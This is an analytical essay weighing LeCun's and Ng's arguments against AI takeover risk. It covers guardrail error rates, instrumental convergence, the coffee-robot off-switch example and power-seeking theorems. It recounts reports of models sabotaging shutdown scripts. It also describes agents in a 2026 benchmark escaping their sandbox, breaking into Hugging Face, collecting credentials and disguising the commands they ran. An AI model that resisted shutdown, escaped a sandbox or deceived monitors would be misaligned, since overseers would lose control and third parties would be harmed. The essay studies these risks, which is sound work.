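LeCun's own account of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much depends on the wording of an objective. He told Forlini that OpenAI's agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes him as saying that his own kind of system can only accomplish the goals people give it. If he is right on both counts, doing exactly what people asked does not prevent such break-ins. An objective-driven agent with the same task would also have needed a guardrail against breaking into other organisations' computers, and someone would have had to think of that guardrail beforehand.

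The most detailed objection to the 2022 paper concerns the intrinsic cost. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that nobody knows what code to put in that module to make a highly capable AI controllable. LeCun's suggestions include costs for hunger, pain and a lack of novelty. Byrnes thinks each would give an AI a reason to resist human control, since people might, for example, decline to recharge it. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead", which applies to almost any goal.

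LeCun also suggests building in something like empathy, with a low cost when the system perceives joy in nearby people and a high one when it perceives their pain. He gives no method, so Byrnes guesses at one. People would score video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. A neural network would learn to predict the scores, and engineers would then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost module. Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip so that they constantly praise it. The network might score this scene almost perfectly because the training examples included nothing like it. Byrnes acknowledges that LeCun may have had a different method in mind, but any method that learns to recognise harm from examples has to cope with situations unlike those examples. Freezing the network stops it from getting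 worse but also makes its existing mistakes permanent.

Even a perfectly worded guardrail relies on the system's internal description of the world, which the system learns to produce. LeCun proposes to build the world model with JEPA, the joint embedding predictive architecture. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) explains that one encoder turns what the system has observed, such as a segment of video, into an abstract representation. A second encoder does the same for the next segment, and a predictor learns to get from the first representation to the second. The system doesn't have to predict every pixel, because the encoder can drop details that are hard to predict, such as the exact positions of leaves on trees beside a road. But a toddler's sudden lurch is also hard to predict, and if the encoder drops it, no guardrail that relies on the representation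 can respond to it.

### Why a wider search makes errors worse

Suppose the planner considers 10,000 candidate plans, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the guardrail misses only 1 harmful plan in 1,000. On average, one harmful plan gets through. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The planner will carry out a harmful plan that gets through if it scores best among the remaining plans.

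How often that happens depends on whether harmful plans tend to score well. If they score no better than the others, the planner will choose the one that slipped through about once in 9,000 times, because there are about 9,000 safe plans it could choose instead. If harmful plans score better because they take shortcuts, as the direct route past the toddler did, the chance of choosing one could approach 63%. By comparison, a system that generated one plan at random and checked it with the same guardrail would end up with an accepted harmful plan only once in 10,000 attempts.

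| Candidate plans | Harmful plans | Average number missed | Chance of missing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 | More than 99.99% |

The guardrail is equally accurate in every row, so a more capable planner that considers more options needs a more accurate guardrail to stay as safe as before. To bring the chance of a miss down to 1% with 10,000 candidates, the guardrail could miss only about 1 harmful plan in 100,000.

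Engineers could add a second guardrail. If each misses 1 harmful plan in 1,000 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1 in a million, and the 63% falls to 0.1%. This is a point in LeCun's favour, since his design allows any number of guardrails. But if both guardrails work from the same learned representation, they may well make the same mistakes, and the second would add little. A single guardrail's misses would also tend to cluster, because similar plans would get past it for the same reason. Clustering makes it less likely that at least one harmful plan gets through, but if one does, many others probably will too.

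The example also assumes that the planner chooses candidate plans without regard to the guardrail's weaknesses. LeCun prefers a search that repeatedly makes small changes that lower the predicted cost. If the cost module gives a bad plan too low a cost, this kind of search tends to move towards that plan. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that enjoys films of happy people because they raise its empathy score, and then finds that certain altered textures raise the score even more. This would be harmless until someone wanted to turn the film off, which the AI might resist.

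### Errors in prediction

Guardrails check the states that the world model predicts, so they are only as good as its predictions. If each prediction has a 1% chance of leaving out something important, a 50-step plan has about a 40% chance of containing at least one such error. LeCun uses the same arithmetic against LLMs.

He answers that the system replans after every action or two, so it can correct many errors before they matter, and that its long-range predictions are more abstract, which makes them easier to get right. Someone travelling from New York to Paris can plan to take a taxi to the airport without predicting every turn. Replanning would save the toddler who crawled behind the sofa, but it wouldn't help if the first action were irreversible and did its damage later.

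The world model can also predict several possible futures, and in LeCun's slides the planner can prepare for either the average case or the worst case. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, a planner that samples 20 futures will miss it 82% of the time. Planning for the worst case would be safer, but a robot that planned for every conceivable accident might never pick up the tea. In 2023 LeCun listed planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve.

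The planner also simulates only a limited number of steps and relies on the critic to estimate later costs. The critic learns by comparing past states with the intrinsic costs that followed them. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But the critic must keep learning, so its estimates can drift. Byrnes adds that past experience provides little information about situations the system has never been in, and an AI capable of inventing new technology would often consider such situations.

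LeCun's design doesn't always check actions in advance either. Planning is slow, and the system's single world model can handle only one task at a time. LeCun therefore has the system train a separate policy to imitate the planner's choices. The policy then acts without using the world model or the cost module, so no guardrail would block an action. Training only makes acceptable actions more likely, which is LeCun's own complaint about LLMs. Engineers could require a check before each action, but they would lose some of the speed that the policy was meant to provide.

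### Builders who leave the guardrails out

Even if a system cannot remove its own guardrails, a person could build it without them. Bengio thinks some people might do this deliberately because they would welcome AI rulers. He also thinks companies might skimp on safety when it conflicts with profit, and cites fossil fuel companies and the drug thalidomide as precedents. LeCun's design could make it easier to leave out the guardrails because it keeps the objectives separate from the world model. Someone with a copy of the world model could attach different objectives to it, and LeCun wants the base models of future AI assistants to be open to everyone.

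His answer in the MIT slides is that the bad people's AI will be inferior to the "Good Guys' AI police". This assumes that the defenders will have better systems and that better systems can stop an attack in time; it no longer relies on safety by construction. The answer is more convincing about extinction than about catastrophe, because an attack stopped late might cause a catastrophe without causing extinction.

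### The comparison with jet engines

LeCun told TIME in 2023 that making superintelligent AI safe was an engineering problem that "we haven't even begun to solve", but he expects engineers to solve it gradually. In his view, people who fear a sudden takeover imagine something like building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and putting a thousand passengers on it without a test flight. He said anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but making one reliable takes expertise. In his MIT slides, he proposes aligning AI by trial and error, with tests in sandboxes.

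This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a list of possible failures proves the design hopeless, because engineers don't have to know a guardrail's error rate in advance if they can measure it and reduce it. But the table above points to a weakness in the comparison. A jet engine doesn't search for ways around its safety devices, so bench tests give a good idea of how it will behave in service. A planner's failure rate depends on how widely it searches, and a more capable model may fail in ways that tests on its predecessor never revealed. Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to patch the loopholes a superintelligent system found. Byrnes thinks they would struggle even with a failing example running on their own computers, because nobody has yet made neural networks robust to unfamiliar inputs that a search has selected to fool them.

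LeCun's view of the Hugging Face incident is also relevant to his plan to test AI in sandboxes. He called such incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI laboratories lacked a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. He may be right that competent engineers would have prevented the incident, but the chance of disaster depends on the engineers who build advanced AI, and by his account some of the leading ones could not build a secure sandbox.

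Timing also matters in this comparison, because airliners took decades to become very safe. Engineers have decades to improve guardrails on weaker systems if AGI is that far away, but much less time if it is five to ten years away, unless developers wait until the guardrails are ready. The argument that guardrails *can* work doesn't depend on AGI being distant, but LeCun's confidence that they *will* work when people need them may partly depend on it.

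### What LeCun and his colleagues have built

By 2026 researchers had built several JEPA models and shown that at least one of them could plan. The abstract for V-JEPA 2, reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, describes a version of the model that predicts the effects of a robot's actions. The researchers trained it on less than 62 hours of robot video, then used it to control robot arms in two laboratories where they had collected no training data. They gave the model pictures of the desired result, and the arms picked up objects and put them in place. The experiment tested whether the system could plan its way to a goal, not whether a guardrail would stop it from reaching the goal by a harmful route.

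The world models are still unreliable. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that recent preprints from LeCun's circle showed current models to be brittle. Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve…* (2026) reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero, in a study released on 29 October, claimed that a small, well-trained model formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. Better predictions would make guardrails more dependable, but they would also make the planner more capable, and so better at finding gaps in the guardrails.

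LeCun's company AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion to develop world models. It eventually wants to build a "universal world model" as the basis for a general intelligent system, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. AMI Labs' website describes its systems as "controllable and safe" and able to plan "subject to safety guardrails", but gives no test results. In September 2026 its co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still doing research and had no products or timetable to announce, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*.

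None of these accounts includes a test of the safety claim. To test it, researchers would have to give a planner a task that it could do better by causing harm, then measure how often harmful plans got past the guardrails as they let it search more plans. One area AMI Labs intends to work on is industrial process control, where guardrails have their best chance because engineers can directly measure and limit quantities such as temperature and pressure. Success in a factory would be much weaker evidence about a superintelligent system, which would need guardrails against harms that no instrument can measure and that nobody may have thought of.

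## Does intelligence bring a drive for power?

LeCun thinks machines will not seek power unless people give them the drive to, because intelligence and the desire for power are separate things. He made this case most fully in 2019 with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in *Scientific American*'s "Don't Fear the Terminator." If they are right, gaps in guardrails matter less because machines will have no reason to exploit them, and the risk of a takeover is low whenever AGI arrives.

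### The argument from evolution

Humans descend from primates that were often violent, and among them intelligence helped individuals win rank and reproduce. Zador and LeCun think this history leads people to assume that anything intelligent will want to dominate. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. On this view, intelligence is a tool, like horns or claws, and does not supply the goal. Natural selection gave animals their goals by wiring the drives to survive and reproduce into even the simplest nervous systems. AI never went through natural selection, so it will pursue whatever goals people set for it.

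The essay's evidence comes from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, though competing males sometimes fight over them. Males and females of the same species presumably differ little in intelligence, so something else must explain the fighting, and the essay suggests testosterone. It adds that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

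This is good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce a desire to dominate. But male elephants fight because winning brings them offspring. They need an evolved urge to fight because they can't work out that benefit for themselves. A machine that could work out what it would gain from power might seek it without such an urge.

LeCun made a short version of the same argument in 2023, when he said that people who fear a takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. Mogg reported in *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown* that LeCun applied this argument even to superintelligent AI, calling its escape from human control "not the way anything works in the world".

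The 2019 essay is about whether machines would turn on people of their own accord, and it is far less reassuring about how people might use them. Zador and LeCun expect armies to use AI as a weapon, and they say that at worst superintelligent robots might fight World War III under human command. Someone could therefore accept the whole essay and still think the risk of catastrophe is high.

### Power as a means

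LeCun's critics can accept all of the biology. Bengio also thinks it would be a mistake to assume future AI will share our base instincts. The opposing argument, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to stay running and gain resources. Stephen Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Russell, whom Byrnes quotes on fetching coffee, has publicly defended it against LeCun.

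The argument starts with a system that chooses actions by predicting how well they will achieve its goal. Plans in which it stays on tend to score higher, because it can achieve almost no goal once someone has switched it off. Plans that acquire money, computing power and information also tend to score higher, because these are useful for most goals. So do plans that stop people from changing the goal, because a system with a new goal would no longer pursue the old one. People can switch the system off, change its goal and compete with it for resources. If it is capable enough to overcome them, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so, the highest-scoring plan may be one that takes away their power.

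The early steps are hard to deny for a system that really plans this way. The last step follows only if the machine could win and its goal doesn't rule it out, and most of the dispute is about whether both conditions will ever hold at once.

Bostrom agrees with LeCun that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. LeCun concludes that engineers are free to choose a safe goal, while Bostrom concludes that the machine's intelligence will not correct an unsafe one. These conclusions are compatible, and whether they are reassuring depends on how well engineers choose the goal.

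Bengio describes another route to the same behaviour, in which an AI trained to maximise a reward might take control of the mechanism that delivers it. The AI would then have to keep control to go on collecting the reward, so it would have a reason to protect itself even though nobody had asked it to. He also doubts that people could bargain with such a system, because deals hold only while neither side is confident of defeating the other.

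### A robot fetching coffee

Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. In a 2019 Facebook thread, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he described it as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model that specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability of each result and the reward. A human has some chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best policy is to press the button, although nobody has programmed in hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

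In a milder case, the robot can disable its own off switch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that success is worth 1 and there is a 30% chance that someone will switch the robot off before it gets back. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.7. Disabling the switch makes success certain but takes time and effort worth 0.1, which leaves 0.9, so the robot disables it.

LeCun proposes putting a safeguard in the objective. A penalty of 0.5 for disabling the switch reduces that plan's value to only 0.4, so the robot leaves the switch alone. Russell replies that the robot then looks for another plan. For instance, it might lock the door of the room where people can reach the switch, which lowers the plan's value by 0.15.

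| Plan | Value with no penalty | Value with a 0.5 penalty for disabling the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Disable the switch | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Lock the door | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The designers can add a penalty for locking doors, but then the robot might wait until everyone is asleep. A plan that removes the 30% chance of a shutdown is worth carrying out if doing so, including the penalty, lowers the robot's reward by less than 0.3. The designers have to find every such plan and penalise it enough, and a more capable robot will find more of them. They could instead penalise anything that makes a shutdown less likely, but the robot would need a reliable way to recognise such actions, which is again the problem of writing guardrails.

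Russell himself proposes that we stop giving machines a fixed objective that they treat as certainly correct. Suppose the robot believes that people will switch it off only when carrying on would be worth −1. Then in the 30% of cases where they would reach for the switch, the robot is better off stopping. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 0.7, but disabling it is now worth only 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.3, so the robot leaves it alone without any penalty. This works only while the robot regards people's decisions as good evidence about what it should do.

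Zador objected that killing people would be risky for any robot that wasn't omnipotent, because humans would retaliate. The same numbers partly support him. If an attempt to disable the switch has a 25% chance of failing and getting the robot shut down, it is worth 0.75 − 0.1, or 0.65, and the robot does better to leave the switch alone. If the chance of failure falls to 5%, the attempt is worth 0.85. Retaliation would deter machines less as they became more capable, so Zador's objection would become less reassuring as AGI came closer.

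LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, so people can turn it off. That is true of a single errand, but some jobs are never finished. Elliot Olds, another participant, had given the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. Companies are likely to want AI for many jobs of that kind.

### What divided them in 2019

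LeCun didn't dispute Russell's mathematics. He said it would matter only in "a fantasy world" where people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines but gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". Cars without brakes would kill people too, he said, but nobody builds them. He argued that even if the safeguards failed, a superintelligent machine would still be limited by physics and vulnerable to physical attack. A second machine built only to neutralise it, he added, would win every time if it had similar computing resources.

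He also claimed that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate. This may be true of animals, which plan only a little way ahead, but the coffee robot compares total values, so a gain of 0.2 counts the same whether it comes from coffee or from staying switched on.

Near the end, LeCun said he thought he and Russell agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be changeable, and people must change them when bad effects appear. He thought they might disagree about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence and had a badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable" objective.

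Instrumental convergence could explain that "somehow", because a capable system with a bad objective would have a reason to stop people from changing it. LeCun thought engineers could edit a machine's objective whenever they liked, since they have access to its software, but Russell was thinking of a machine that might stop them. The essay was about whether AI would have a drive for power, but the two men ended up disagreeing about whether people would notice and correct a bad objective in time.

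LeCun and Russell used Facebook, where LeCun worked, as a test case. LeCun said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, once the side effects had become clear. Russell replied that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, which LeCun had said only extremely stupid people would do. Both had a point, since Facebook did run the system with the wrong objective but later corrected it, and the system had no means of resisting the correction.

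LeCun said that threats to humanity's existence have to be "explicitly designed as such". Russell offered fossil-fuel companies as a counterexample, since nobody created corporations to endanger humanity. His example shows that a badly chosen objective can cause enormous harm by accident, though people dispute whether climate change is an existential threat.

LeCun also suggested using equally powerful AI systems to set objectives for the others. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images or other data and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real examples. Bengio answered that discriminators tend to be biased. If engineers freeze the discriminator and train the first network against it, the first network ends up producing the same output repeatedly because the discriminator accepts it. An AI that judges other AIs would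 therefore have to keep learning, and its mistakes would affect the systems it judges.

Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing the problem, while Russell was not. LeCun never adopted that figure. Two people who accepted it could still disagree about whether the remaining 0.1% was worth worrying about.

LeCun also raised AGI's distance, saying that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for autonomous AI, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". He told Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained systems in advance, he said, and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective, so they could not spontaneously depart from what they had learned. This argument was about the technology of 2019, whereas his argument about evolution would hold at any date.

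### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Russell showed that seeking power can be optimal for an agent, and Zador replied that it almost never is. Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher writing as turntrout, said in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that both sides should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, given the environment and their beliefs about the agent's likely objective.

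Turner and colleagues tried to answer this question in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They defined the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible reward functions. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open.

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. If the four states' rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is optimal with a probability of 3/4. If staying on let the agent choose among 99 final states, the probability would be 99%. The argument also works without a probability distribution. For any four different rewards, staying on is best in three-quarters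 of the ways to assign them to the states.

The theorems assume a finite environment and an agent that follows the best possible policy for its reward function. Real trained systems do not follow such a policy. The theorems also show only that unsafe objectives are common among all possible objectives, not how common they are among those engineers would choose. LeCun could reply that an engineer who gives a high reward for shutting down on request has picked a safe one. "Power" here means having options. An agent that avoids being shut down has kept its options open, but it may be far from trying to control anybody.

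The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes how far this kind of reasoning goes. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to do. He finds that it would tend towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and allow more choices later. He doesn't find a general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concludes that the tendencies he does find support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best, since they may be small.

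The tendency Gallow describes, for agents to preserve their desires, still counts against LeCun's 2019 argument, which relied on people being able to change a machine's objective. But Gallow and Turner both reason about desires or rewards in general. Real systems get theirs from training, so finding out how often these systems seek power will partly require experiments.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

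Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found some early evidence in 2025. It gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. Some of OpenAI's models sabotaged the shutdown script so that they could finish, occasionally even when told to allow the shutdown. This closely resembles the coffee robot, although it happened in a staged test.

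The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a real incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires agents to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the agents rarely gave up. They found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared service that supplied software packages, and then that they could use it to reach the internet.

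OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

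Instrumental convergence predicts some of this. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Nobody had given them those goals. Agents also developed a way to make their records show one command while they ran another, and Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the transcripts they examined.

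Other findings fit the theory less well. Agents with little budget left sometimes volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. A system devoted only to its own task would have no reason to do that. OpenAI attributes this to agents adopting goals from one another without enough suspicion. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted the word "GO". Other agents refused to take part and described the attack as unethical in their reasoning.

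### "Exactly what they've been asked to do"

LeCun told Forlini that the agents only did what people had asked. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* takes a similar view, describing the break-in as obedience rather than rebellion. It defines agency as the ability to set one's own goals, and argues that the agents showed none because they were pursuing a goal people had assigned. It proposes the ability to refuse a task as a test of agency. Some agents did refuse to join the attack, but they were refusing requests from other agents, not the task itself.

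LeCun's remark misdescribes the instructions. OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit particular software, and it calls what they did "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway. LeCun is more accurate about where the behaviour came from, since it began as an attempt to pass a test that people had set.

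But the critics had predicted trouble from exactly that cause. Russell's robot disables its off switch because someone asked it for coffee, and he told LeCun in 2019 that the dangerous behaviour had nothing to do with emotions of survival or domination. If the Hugging Face agents broke into another company's computers only to do well on a test, AI can seek access and evade controls without any drive for power. The evolutionary argument may therefore be correct and still give little reason to think AI is safe.

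LeCun can still point to his comparison with brakes, and OpenAI's findings partly support him. When the company later reran the test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's monitoring system, which reads the models' reasoning, wasn't running during the original tests, but the company says it would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

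That is good evidence that brakes can work. But LeCun had asked in 2019 why anyone would be so stupid as to leave them out, and OpenAI, a leading AI company, had an ordinary reason to leave some out. It wanted to find out what its most capable models could do, so it tested them with fewer safeguards than it gives its customers' versions.

The incident also weakens the essay's claim that AI differs from animals because it never went through natural selection. Training is another kind of selection, since it strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. OpenAI found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing the system's limits, became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it. This shows that a system can develop a tendency to get around restrictions without anyone intending it, though such a tendency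 is not a desire to dominate.

LeCun's claim that no AI system was autonomous is also out of date. The agents devised new strategies as they worked, in pursuit of a score they had reasoned about themselves. LeCun still thinks LLM-based agents are a dead end, and he may regard this as a poor imitation of planning. But one of the reasons he gave in 2019 no longer holds, and he reports no more concern than before, so that reason probably had little effect on how worried he was.

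Whether any of the agents wanted lasting power is a separate question. Wijk and colleagues found that whenever agents explained their tampering with records, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. Activity fell sharply once many of the runs had ended. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, took a more alarmed view than the one in the joint report. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she judged that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. But she also wrote that the agents were "really not trying very hard to be sneaky or play the long game". She fears that a later group could try to hide a lasting presence inside an AI company, but this is a forecast and not something she observed.

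The investigators did not study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. They could not run the main model, and they relied heavily on AI tools to read transcripts too long for people to get through. The incident came from an unusual mixture of impossible tasks, reduced safeguards and very persistent models, so it is weak evidence of how often agents with ordinary work would behave this way.

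It also does not test LeCun's claim that a robot's reason to preserve itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. The agents had the right answers for days but believed the scorer would reject them, so they thought the job was still unfinished. If agents kept collecting credentials after they knew they had finished, access would have become a goal in itself, and they would have something like the drive that Zador and LeCun say only evolution provides.

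## Was distance Andrew Ng's reason, and is it still?

Ng's best-known remark about AI risk relies on distance more plainly than anything LeCun has said. In the mid-2010s, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, Ng repeatedly compared fear of evil AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars. The fullest version is in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Ng imagined people dying of pollution on a colonised Mars hundreds of years from now, and someone asking how he could not care about them. He would answer that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said AI might turn evil too, "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now", but that this was too far off for him to know how to work on it productively.

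Ng was explaining what he chose to work on, and he accepted that the problem might one day be real. He made the same comparison at a conference in March 2016. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he admitted robots might some day be intelligent enough for people to worry about being killed by them. He did not object to a committee studying the question, but said "I don't want to be on it". These remarks are all consistent with believing that AGI carries a 20% risk of extinction.

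Even then, distance wasn't his only reason. In *Andrew Ng Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, a Quora answer he wrote while at Baidu, Ng said of overpopulation on Mars that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet", but he also saw no "realistic path to AI threatening humanity" and said policymakers were wasting resources on "a phantom". Calling the threat a phantom implies that it will never be real, whereas overpopulation on Mars could become a real problem. He may only have meant that there was no path from the AI of the time, which is how he put it to Splinter. So he already doubted the danger itself, but distance was the argument he developed.

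### From centuries to decades

Ng's guess of "hundreds" or "thousands" of years was about when AI might turn evil, not when AGI would arrive. When Splinter's interviewer asked whether he expected sentient AI in 40 years, Ng replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He said translation software had processed far more Chinese and English than any person could read, but still translated much worse than a person. The interviewer noted that this didn't answer the question.

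Ng came closer to giving a date in 2023, when he and LeCun discussed a proposal to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he hoped for another 30 or 50 years of exciting progress, "and then maybe we'll have some sort of AGI", which would be between about 2053 and 2073. He has been vaguer since. According to The Hans India's *Andrew Ng*, he called AGI overhyped in a 2025 talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator and said humans would be able to do many things that AI couldn't "for a long time". In August 2026, The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026) summarized an interview in which he defined AGI as AI that could do any intellectual task a human can. He said it had not arrived, because AI still couldn't write a PhD thesis or learn to drive somewhere unfamiliar after a few minutes' practice. The summary gives no date for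 its arrival.

Ng's estimates of centuries and decades are for different events, so they don't show that his timeline shrank while he stayed calm. In the 2023 conversation he also said that an AI escape was implausible "for decades or maybe centuries or maybe even longer", which is close to what he had told Splinter. He explained that an escape would require AGI, which would probably take decades, and that the AGI would then have to outsmart billions of people who didn't want it to harm them. By this reasoning, AGI would still have to outsmart those people even if it arrived in five years.

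Ng also gave a reason that doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. He said that even the most powerful governments can't switch off a pathogen once it is loose, but that they can pass laws that make companies shut down their servers. This would still be true of an AGI that ran in a few companies' data centres, but it is much less reassuring about models that anyone can download, because a government would have to find and stop every copy. Ng is a prominent defender of such models, and later that year he told the Senate that he expected open-sourcing AI to help make it safe.

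### An estimate with no term for arrival

In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio and many others signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Ng responded in his newsletter letter *Existential Risk?* (2023), where he wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but didn't understand how AI could lead to human extinction. He felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, so he said he would talk to people who took the risk seriously and report back.

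By December, Ng had spoken with many of the leading people worried about AI, but they had not persuaded him. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he wrote "I just don't get it" and said he saw no plausible path to extinction. He thought most arguments for one came down to "it could happen", and he could not disprove them, just as he could not prove that radio signals from Earth would not bring aliens to wipe us out. He then took the scenario of an AI takeover within the next hundred years, broke it into steps and multiplied their probabilities.

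| Step | Ng's estimate | Ng's reason |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Below 1 in 1,000 | Today's advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm |
| Other leading AI systems don't notice and stop it | Below 1 in 100 | Companies, universities and society are getting better at identifying AI risks |
| It gains the ability to kill everyone | Below 1 in 100 | Nuclear weapons and similar tools have safeguards, and killing everyone probably means making Earth uninhabitable |

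Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 1 in 10 million, and none of the steps is the arrival of AGI. Ng also calculated that a risk of this size per century would lead to extinction about once in a billion years, which assumes that every century is equally dangerous. Someone who thought the risk was low only because AGI was far away would expect later centuries to be more dangerous.

Ng's timeline could have implicitly lowered his risk estimate, but not by much. If he gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving within the century, his implied risk if AGI arrives would be at most 1 in a million. A worried forecaster might give AGI an 80% chance of arriving in that time and put the overall risk at 20%. Their risk estimates would differ by a factor of 2 million and their arrival probabilities by a factor of 8, so on the logarithmic measure timelines would account for about 14% of the disagreement.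 That share would be smaller if Ng gave AGI a higher chance of arriving, as his remark about 30 or 50 years suggests.

Ng called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable. It covers only one route to extinction, although Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, presented it as Ng's odds of AI causing extinction by any route. But Ng added that he believed the risk of this scenario was "vanishingly small".

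A bigger problem than the exact numbers is that multiplying probabilities works only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. An AI that had evaded every other leading system would probably be unusually capable, so it would be more likely than an ordinary system to gain a way to kill everyone. The other systems might also share its faults. In the Hugging Face break-in, hundreds of agents joined the attack, though others refused. Those agents all came from one company's tests, so they are weak evidence of how rival companies' systems would treat a rogue, but they still make 99% confidence hard to justify.

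Suppose the chance of a rogue system is 1 in 20 and the chance that the others fail to stop it is 1 in 2. With Ng's figure for the last step, the total is 1 in 4,000. That is 2,500 times his estimate, but many people would still call it low. Someone who doesn't share Ng's confidence that AI systems will behave well and police each other could therefore stay fairly calm about extinction, because humanity is hard to wipe out, but should be much more worried about catastrophe.

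### Airplanes and hammers

On Bloomberg TV on 17 September 2026, Ng called fears of extinction "much more science fiction than science". NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science* reported that he accepted that AI poses real risks, including through its cybersecurity capabilities, and wanted the industry to concentrate on "practical engineering problems". Ng also accuses companies of exaggerating the danger to gain publicity, investment and protection from competitors. Hinton replied to this accusation in 2023 that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, according to SiliconANGLE's *Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown* (2023).

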